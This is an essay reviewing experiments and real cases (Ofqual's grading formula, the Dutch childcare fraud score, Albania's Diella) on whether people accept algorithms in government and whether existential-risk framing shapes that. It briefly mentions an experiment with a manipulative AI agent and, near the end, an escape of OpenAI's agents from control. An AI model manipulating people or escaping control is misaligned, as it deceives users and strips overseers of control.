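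Principal-agent theory needs adjusting for AI because software has no motive to shirk. Wuttke and colleagues argue that an AI system's results can still differ from what the government wants because of biased data, model errors or badly defined goals. The theory also assumes that the principal sets the terms, which is doubtful when a government buys a system from a company and then dismisses the staff who used to do the work. The researchers also borrow an idea from political science, that a principal wants a competent agent but finds a much more competent one difficult to supervise or overrule. A tax office can have the same problem with simple software if nobody there understands it.

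From this they derive three problems:

- **Assessability** is whether anyone can understand how the system reaches its decisions.
- **Dependency** is whether the government could take the work back if it wanted to.
- **Contestability** is whether people can effectively challenge a decision.

They expect these problems to produce "failure by success". A system that works well makes government faster and more popular, so governments use AI more widely, and people notice only later that nobody can explain, reverse or contest its decisions.

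### What 1,198 Britons read

The researchers recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, matching the population by sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each participant read three descriptions, about tax, welfare and bail, and could not move on for 30 seconds. For each subject, they saw one of five versions at random. The first described human officials, and the second AI and its benefits. The other three repeated the favourable text about AI and each added a paragraph on one of the three problems.

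In the dependency version of the tax scenario, the tax authority has laid off many of its auditors. When the AI makes systematic errors in the returns of self-employed people, nobody left has the expertise to find the cause, and the authority can hardly go back to human auditing. In the assessability version, the manufacturer won't disclose how it trained the system, and critics suspect that the system is more generous to the wealthy. The AI marks each return as correct or incorrect but never gives reasons. The contestability version resembles the benefits office scenario, in which officials approve almost everything without looking.

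After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control on scales from 1 to 7.

| Description | Trust in government | Sense of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, but government depends on it | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, but decisions are hard to contest | Below 3.21 | 5.36 |
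| AI with benefits, but nobody can assess it | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |

All three problems more than cancelled the gain in trust, even though participants had just read about the same faster refunds and lower costs. They also raised the sense of losing control far more than the favourable description did. In the dependency version, that sense was 1.29 points higher than with human officials. The favourable description alone accounts for 0.36 points of the increase, and the added paragraph on dependency accounts for the other 0.93.

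In a pre-test, 301 participants seemed to understand the problems as the researchers intended. For example, those who read about dependency agreed much more strongly (by 1.57 points) that the government could no longer function without AI.

Participants also said whether the state should use more AI, less AI or about the same amount. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of those who read about one of the problems wanted less. "Less" here means less than in the description, where AI checks every return and experts have gone, so these answers are not a clear rejection of AI. Someone who wants AI to catch typing errors and officials to do the rest would, without changing her mind, say "more" after reading about human officials and "less" after reading about a tax office that can't function without AI.

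(One of the percentages for human officials may be a mistake. The working paper gives 45.4% both for the share who wanted more AI and for the share who felt a lack of control.)

### Losing control without a takeover

None of the descriptions of the tax or welfare systems mentions superintelligence or extinction. The systems check forms, and the problems described arise from job cuts, trade secrets and slow appeals. People still felt a strong loss of control. This result is the best experimental evidence that the fear of delegating decisions has a source independent of existential-risk framing, and that a government's choices could increase or reduce that fear.

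The descriptions do share an element with the extinction story, which is loss of control. In the dependency version, the tax authority is "at the mercy of the AI system" and can't correct it or do without it. Bostrom's readers would mean much the same thing by loss of control, though here it affects a single office and doesn't involve a highly intelligent machine. To find out whether participants had a takeover in mind, researchers could ask people beforehand how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. If those who fear extinction react no more strongly than others to the paragraph about dependency, the two fears are probably separate.

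It is less clear that AI is the problem, because no version described human officials who refuse to give reasons, can't be replaced and handle complaints about their own decisions. People would presumably feel a loss of control under such officials too. Without that comparison, the large effects could mostly be a reaction to bad government. The added paragraphs also go well beyond an abstract problem. They include actual errors, suspected favouritism towards the rich and, in one case, the phrase "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", so readers hardly had to infer that something was wrong.

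The favourable description had a smaller effect, which is harder to attribute to bad government because everything in the description goes well. Wuttke and colleagues had made no prediction about this effect. They suggest that any use of AI may feel impersonal and alien. A simpler possibility is that the wording of one of the two questions raised agreement. It mentioned decisions by "anonymous forces", and a computer is almost by definition more anonymous than a trained official, so people could agree more without feeling more helpless. Separate results for the two questions would show how much the wording matters.

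"Failure by success" is a claim about what happens over years, but participants in the experiment read about the benefits and then the problem within a few minutes. Someone who has received her tax refund quickly for ten years might care less about a warning that nobody understands the software, or she might feel more betrayed when it fails. The researchers acknowledge that reactions to real systems could differ.

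### Passed over by an algorithm

In a field experiment in early 2023, American workers experienced an algorithm's decision firsthand instead of reading about one, and some were also shown bad news about AI. The experiment ran on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs, and 1,502 workers completed it.

In the first survey, workers said whether they supported using a predictive algorithm instead of a human to make various public decisions. These included where to send police patrols, who gets parole, food stamps or a visa, and where to put street lights and homeless shelters. Most opposed using an algorithm, especially for decisions that punish someone. They were more open to algorithms that help people, particularly when the decision concerns a neighbourhood or group rather than one person.

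The researchers then offered two jobs. One paid $1, and the other paid $3 and supposedly suited people who are good at "seeing the bigger picture". Three days later, the researchers told workers who accepted the invitation which job they had got and whether an algorithm or a member of staff, with a name such as Danielle, had decided. In fact the assignment was random, and both jobs involved the same work.

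Workers who missed out on the better job complained about whichever boss they had. One wrote that algorithms have bugs and that missing out wasn't the worker's own fault. Another wrote that Danielle, the human boss, had no idea what the worker could do. Workers with an algorithm for a boss were less satisfied and put in less effort. But when an apparently different employer surveyed them several days later, they supported algorithms in government as much as workers with a human boss did. This was true whether the algorithm had given them the better job or the worse one.

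This is evidence that people judge different uses of AI separately. If they had one feeling about everything called AI, losing $2 to an algorithm should have made participants at least slightly less willing to let one decide who gets food stamps. They had clearly noticed the algorithm, because they were annoyed enough to work less carefully. But in the experiment with a manipulative AI agent, a bad experience did reduce trust in AI in general. The results may differ because the experiments asked different questions, and someone can trust AI less overall without changing her mind about a particular use. Being manipulated may also be worse than missing a small bonus.

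### What bad news did

For the other part of the experiment, the workers' job was to read eight comments by experts and rate how positive or negative each was. Some groups read about the effects of AI and others about future fashion trends, and seven of the eight comments were positive for some groups and negative for others. The comments on AI came from a 2018 survey of more than 900 experts by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

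One negative comment was about how software can discriminate by race even without data on a person's race, by using related facts such as living in a poor neighbourhood. When workers in the negative group were asked which comment was the most convincing, about a quarter chose one about racial discrimination and unfairness, and almost as many chose one about using data on groups to decide about individuals. These risks are immediate, and none of the comments that the researchers quote or describe is about extinction.

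Reading comments about AI changed people's views of its use in government, and the change was still visible four to seven days later. The effect was clearest for the decision on where to step up enforcement against illegal building. Compared with workers who had read about fashion, those who read mostly negative comments about AI were 8 percentage points less likely to support using an algorithm, and those who read mostly positive comments were 12 points more likely. Positive comments also had a stronger effect than negative ones overall.

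The 8-point result may not be typical, because the researchers looked at several decisions, and a result that stands out among several is often partly due to luck. Neither kind of comment made much difference on parole and restraining orders, where support was lowest to begin with. Some people may have had firm views about punishment, and others may already have given the lowest possible answer.

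Workers responded to comments that challenged their existing views. Sceptics became more favourable after reading about AI's benefits, and people who had been favourable became less so after reading about its dangers. Negative comments hardly affected the sceptics. The comments about AI didn't change opinions on unrelated policies, such as background checks for gun buyers, so their effect wasn't simply due to a change in mood.

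This experiment's design seems to come closer than any other to an ideal test of existential-risk framing, differing only in the subject of the bad news. A researcher could replace the eight comments with warnings about extinction, keep a comparison group that reads about discrimination, and change nothing else.

If people respond to relevant reasons, as the results suggest, an experiment that warned them about superintelligence should find a smaller effect than the comments on discrimination had. The comment about race gave workers a reason to doubt algorithms that make exactly the kind of decision they were later asked about. A warning about superintelligence gives them much less reason to doubt software that decides where to send building inspectors. Fear could still make the effect larger, since the thought of everyone dying is more upsetting than a flaw in some data. The surveys by Pickering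 and colleagues are consistent with that possibility, because people who were scared of AI were less willing to let it into politics.

In February 2023, only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT, and the statement on extinction came out three months later. People with weaker opinions are easier to persuade, so the same comments might have less effect now. But few of those workers can have heard as much about AI and extinction as Americans have in 2026, so they were less likely to be thinking of a takeover when they answered.

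### Which recruiter comes first

All these experiments ask people to judge AI, but refusing AI means leaving the decision to a human. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a survey experiment that compared the two. More than 11,000 people in Austria, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom estimated how likely they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job. They answered once for AI recruiters and once for human recruiters, in random order.

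People who thought about AI first were more concerned about discrimination by humans than people who answered about humans first. Answering about humans first made people less concerned about AI. Florian Stoeckel, a professor at Exeter, concludes that people start to notice the faults of human decision-makers when AI is a possible alternative, and that this could make some people more open to AI.

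Another explanation is that people adjust their second answer to fit their first. Suppose someone would normally rate the risk as 6 out of 10 for AI and 4 for humans. To seem consistent, they may raise the human rating to 5 if they rated AI first, or lower the AI rating to 5 if they rated humans first. Both results would then appear without the person having thought about anyone's faults. This explanation works only if people usually consider AI the greater risk. The University of Exeter announcement doesn't report whether they do, and it gives no figures for the size of the effects.

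It is risky to infer from a question about AI alone how people would choose between AI and an official. A warning about AI might lower a claimant's opinion of the benefits software, but she might still prefer it to the officials if one of them had lost her documents twice. An experiment on existential-risk framing that asked only about AI would record her as a case of spillover without measuring that preference.

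## Cases of algorithms in public office and public services

Participants in experiments judge hypothetical tax offices whose decisions don't affect them. Outside experiments, people have had real grades and benefits at stake, and a few have been able to vote for a chatbot. These cases show what people complained about, although they can't isolate the effect of existential-risk framing. If warnings of extinction had made the public generally afraid of machines that make decisions, some of that fear should appear in the protests, inquiries and lawsuits.

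### Grades by formula

In March 2020, the British government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England, because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. It expected the estimates to be too generous and to vary between schools, so it used a formula to standardise them. The worry about generosity was justified, since the share of A and A* grades rose from about a quarter to well over a third when the teachers' grades eventually counted.

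For each school and subject, Ofqual started with the grades of earlier students and adjusted them for the ability of the new ones. Leaving aside some later corrections, the calculation was:

predicted share of a grade = past share + r × (q − p)

Here q is the share that this year's students would be expected to get, based on their exam results at 16, and p is the same figure for the earlier students. The proportion of this year's students with earlier results on record is r, and the adjustment counts for less when r is low.

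Suppose 10% of a school's past maths students got an A*. This year's 20 students all have earlier results, from which 15% would be expected to get an A*. The equivalent figure for past students is 10%. The predicted share is therefore 10 + 1 × (15 − 10) = 15%, or three students, so the top three in the teacher's ranking get an A* and the fourth cannot, even if the teacher thinks her work deserves one.

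Ofqual delegated grading to a very simple system. The formula set most students' grades, and no official looked at their work. Because past results are a poor guide for small groups, Ofqual used the teachers' grades alone for groups of five or fewer, and gave them some weight in groups of up to about 15. Private schools have more small classes, which helps to explain why their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points while that of comprehensive schools rose by only 2.0.

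On 13 August, students learned that nearly 40% of grades were lower than their teachers had estimated. They protested outside the Department for Education, where some chanted "Fuck the algorithm" and one placard read "Your algorithm doesn't know me". They objected that the formula was unfair to bright students at schools with weak results and that they had no proper way to challenge it. Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams on 15 August, withdrew them within hours, and abandoned the calculated grades on 17 August, except where they were higher than the teachers' estimates.

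The official reviews were about the same problems. Parliament's Education Committee warned in July 2020 that the system might disadvantage some groups of students and that appeals would be hard to make. In *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), the Office for Statistics Regulation concluded that winning public confidence would have been difficult with any model that summer. It urged public bodies to be open about a model's limits and test whether the people affected find the model acceptable.

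The prime minister, Boris Johnson, came closest to science fiction when he told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. The phrase implied that the formula had changed by itself, but it did what Ofqual had designed it to do. *"The algorithm will screw you"* (Heaton, Nichele and colleagues, 2023) examined 18,239 tweets about the affair and found that people also wrote about the algorithm as though it acted by itself, but held the government and Ofqual responsible too. This suggests that people can talk about software as a villain without believing that it has escaped human control.

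In a YouGov survey that the British Computer Society published in September 2020, 53% of adults had no faith in any organisation to use algorithms when making judgements about them, and only 7% trusted schools and colleges to do so. Without a matching survey from before the exam results, the figures can't show how much of the distrust the exam formula caused.

### A fraud score and a harsh law

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. In 2013, after newspapers revealed that a gang had been collecting Dutch benefits on behalf of people in Bulgaria, politicians wanted tougher checks. From that year the authority used a model trained on past claims to score how likely each new claim was to be wrong. Officials examined the claims with the highest scores. Not being a Dutch citizen could raise the score of an applicant's claim.

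Formally, the system only assisted the decision, because an official still checked the claim. But Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official received no explanation of the score. An official who knows only that a computer flagged a claim has reason to look for a fault but doesn't know where to look.

People and laws determined what happened next. A parent who had made a small mistake, such as failing to document part of her own contribution, could have to repay the whole allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019. If officials decided the parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they also refused her an affordable repayment plan. Tens of thousands of families were affected, and some lost their homes.

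The algorithm caused only part of the damage in the Dutch case, which is often described as an algorithm scandal. Human investigators also treated everyone who used certain childcare agencies as a possible fraudster. In 2017 the National Ombudsman investigated one such group of 232 families, who would have faced the same demands even without a risk score. It criticised the authority for stopping their payments without good evidence and taking far too long to answer their objections.

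In July 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary committee's report that December, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts for violating basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned a month later. Both investigations dealt with error, discrimination and the failure to listen to the people affected, and neither treated the affair as a machine takeover.

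Voters did not clearly punish Prime Minister Mark Rutte, whose party gained a seat in the March 2021 election and remained the largest in parliament. But the election took place during the pandemic and was hardly a vote on risk scores, so its result doesn't show whether the Dutch had become more afraid of algorithms.

Pickering and colleagues note that public resistance to algorithms in welfare, criminal sentencing and policing has led to suspensions, outside audits and new rules elsewhere. They also cite a British experiment by Horvath and colleagues (2023), in which people were more supportive of AI in public services when it was accurate and transparent and when they could easily appeal, and less supportive when private companies were involved. Students and parents complained about the same things in 2020, but participants in the experiment raised them without a scandal as the starting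 point.

### A minister with no cousins

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet. Diella was already a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians obtain official documents. It appears on screen as a woman in traditional costume, and Microsoft helped launch the project, according to Courthouse News' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025). Rama said Diella would manage and award all public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for government contracts, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*.

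Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", decided by an impartial system that nobody could bribe or intimidate (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025). He also said that Diella "has no cousins, because cousins are a big issue in Albania" (Arab News, *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister*, 2025). This is a real advantage in a small country where an official may well be related to one of the bidders.

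However, the people who build and run the software may still have relatives to favour. Albania's National Agency for the Information Society developed Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). A year after Diella's appointment, the agency was under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders, as ABC Color reported in *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Its director and deputy director face charges of breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, and a court has ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, according to bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*. None of the accused had been indicted when that article appeared, and Diella's development was not among the suspicious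 tenders. These reports contain no evidence that anyone tampered with Diella, but if the charges are true, the officials in charge of a supposedly incorruptible system were corrupt.

Some Albanian social media users had predicted that "even Diella" would be corrupted and that the stealing would continue. The government had not explained how humans would supervise the system or what would stop someone from manipulating it. The commenters feared misuse rather than an AI takeover, though their comments are too few to gauge public opinion.

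Opposition politicians also called the appointment unconstitutional. When the government had Diella address parliament, the speech used Rama's speaking time because the presidential decree made him responsible for the system. The speech included the complaint that being called unconstitutional "has hurt me", according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*. Software that processes bids has no feelings, so the government was encouraging people to see a tool as a person.

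Diella has the face and voice of the actress Anila Bisha, who agreed to their use for the e-Albania assistant but says she never agreed to become a minister. She sued for €1 million after strangers began calling her Diella in the street. In March, Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reported that a court in Tirana had refused to suspend the system immediately but had allowed her case to continue.

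### Who held the minister's powers

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that concerned Diella. They argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new kind of ministry and that Diella did not meet the constitutional requirements for a minister. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected their request by a majority, as Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reported.

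Albania's Constitutional Court rejected the politicians' challenge to the decrees on Diella, the "virtual minister", partly because it agreed that software can't be a minister. It described Diella as an AI tool for processing procurement data, with no legal personality and no ability to act independently, so the rules on who may become a minister did not apply. The court also found that the decrees gave a responsibility to Rama personally and created no new public powers. Two judges would have struck down the provisions, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

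So the law treated the arrangement as assistance, although Rama had announced it as delegation. The court said that the official or body with the legal power remains responsible for anything done with AI, and that officials can't use the technology as an excuse. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) also lists safeguards that public bodies must provide, including a clear legal basis, human supervision and a way to suspend a system if someone might have manipulated its data.

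The ruling settles who is responsible, but it doesn't stop officials from approving nearly everything the software recommends, as they do in the benefits office that Wuttke and colleagues described. A procurement officer could remain responsible for every contract and still sign whatever Diella produces.

It is unclear whether Diella has reached that point. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* reported that the government had not made public how the software would work, and considered it likely that Diella would at least partly decide which bids win. Rama promoted Diella at the United Nations in September 2026 as a way to make services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). In November the government used a video message in Diella's voice to present a new system of centralised procurement. The script referred to contributing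 to the transformation of procurement, which is much vaguer than awarding every contract. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* gives the government's own figures for Diella's older job as an assistant: over three million interactions since January 2025, help with more than 160,000 documents, and about 20,000 interactions a day with the latest version. If these figures are roughly right, many Albanians are willing to use AI to get a document, but the figures don't show whether they want it to award public contracts.

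No survey of Albanian opinion on Diella accompanies these claims, and the closest figures are about corruption. In September 2026, 92.1% of Albanians considered corruption widespread, the highest share in the Western Balkans, and 60.8% thought it had increased over three years, according to Tirana Times' *RCC Survey* (2026). A year earlier, just after Diella was appointed, 86.6% considered it widespread. If each survey interviewed about 1,000 Albanians, the increase from 86.6% to 92.1% is larger than chance would usually produce.

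The increase doesn't prove that Diella failed. The economist Zef Preçi suggests in Albeu's *BIRN* (2026) that prosecutors have documented schemes people previously only suspected, so perceptions can worsen while investigations improve. Diella is also unlikely to have reduced corruption in tenders if it played little part in them. But the figures do show that the promise of incorruptible procurement had not reassured people about the state as a whole.

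Albania's government, which had an AI minister, also faced months of public anger that year. From late May, people protested against a resort in a protected area, and the movement later took up corruption, living costs and conditions at universities. The anger was mostly about people rather than AI, which Albeu's account of the grievances does not mention.

### Chatbots as candidates

Diella never stood for election, but in Britain's general election of July 2024 the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve". Voters could talk to a chatbot at any time, suggest policies and help decide which ones he should support. The hope was for a representative who always listens, rather than an objective one. If elected, Endacott himself would have been the member of parliament, with no legal obligation to vote as the chatbot's users wished.

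He came last with 179 votes, about 0.3%. In IE University's survey three years earlier, 31% of British respondents had favoured giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm. The difference doesn't mean that support for the idea had fallen that far, because voters in Brighton were also choosing between parties, many had probably never heard of AI Steve, and some who liked the idea of an AI representative may not have wanted to waste a vote on one.

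Victor Miller went further when he ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, the same year. He promised to let VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen) make all the decisions while he carried them out. He had built VIC with ChatGPT after the city refused one of his public records requests. He thought a system able to read every document would know the law better than officials did, a view close to the hope for fully informed decisions.

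The main official objection was that a chatbot isn't a person. Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, argued that only a qualified voter may hold office. Miller appeared on the ballot under his own name, shortened to Vic, and he would have held the mayor's powers if elected. He received 327 votes in the primary, around 3%. OpenAI had meanwhile shut down his original chatbot for breaking its rules on political campaigning, so he had to build another. If the city had handed its decisions to VIC, it would have depended on a company that could shut the chatbot down overnight.

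In 2022 an artist collective in Denmark founded the Synthetic Party. Its chatbot, Leader Lars, drew on the policies of fringe parties to represent the roughly 20% of Danes who don't usually vote. The party's human members promised to carry out the resulting programme, but they collected too few signatures to get on the ballot, according to The Jakarta Post.

These results are poor measures of willingness to delegate, and could overstate or understate it. Some people may have voted for AI Steve or VIC as a joke or a protest against ordinary politicians, without wanting AI to govern. Others may have wanted AI in politics but disliked the man who would hold office. Fear of extinction could also have reduced the candidates' votes, but nobody appears to have asked voters whether it did.

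In 2021, the Finnish parliament ran a much more modest experiment, a hearing in which GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, took the role of an expert witness. The system only assisted members, who could ignore its answers and kept all their powers. Pickering and colleagues describe the hearing as a symbolic event that reflected both curiosity and unease, and say that people debated how much authority such a system should seem to have. In Japan, even proposals to use generative AI to assist with answers in parliament drew strong criticism from senior legislators and the media.

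### How far the cases go

In the lawsuit over Diella, the politicians' reported claims were about presidential powers and the rules for appointing ministers. The case was a good opportunity to argue from fear of superintelligence, and a public AI system that officials or citizens opposed for that reason would be a clear example of spillover. We can infer only so much from the claims, however, because lawyers choose arguments that a court can accept, and a politician who privately worried about superintelligence would still have had to cite the constitution. The court also took up the case in May 2026, before the escape of OpenAI's agents made loss of control a news story.

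The same problem affects the older cases. A student who wants her grade back has reason to talk about her school, but not about the future of humanity. Inquiries are also limited to the questions they are set, and nobody asked the Dutch committee whether parents had started to fear AI. The absence of talk about AI takeover is therefore good evidence that people can reject an algorithm without existential-risk framing, but much weaker evidence that the framing has no effect on them.

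The exam formula and the Dutch risk score are famous because they went wrong. Systems that work, such as software that catches a typing error on a tax form, rarely lead to protests or inquiries. Someone who read only about the scandals would overestimate how often public algorithms fail and how angry people are about them. Researchers would need to list all the systems that governments introduced in a given period, including the ones nobody complained about, to find out how people react to algorithms in general.

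The technology has also changed since 2020. Ofqual's formula could only produce grades, and someone with a spreadsheet could have repeated much of the calculation. An AI agent can take a long series of steps that nobody specified in advance, so a fear of losing control that would have been absurd then may be reasonable when a government uses an agent.
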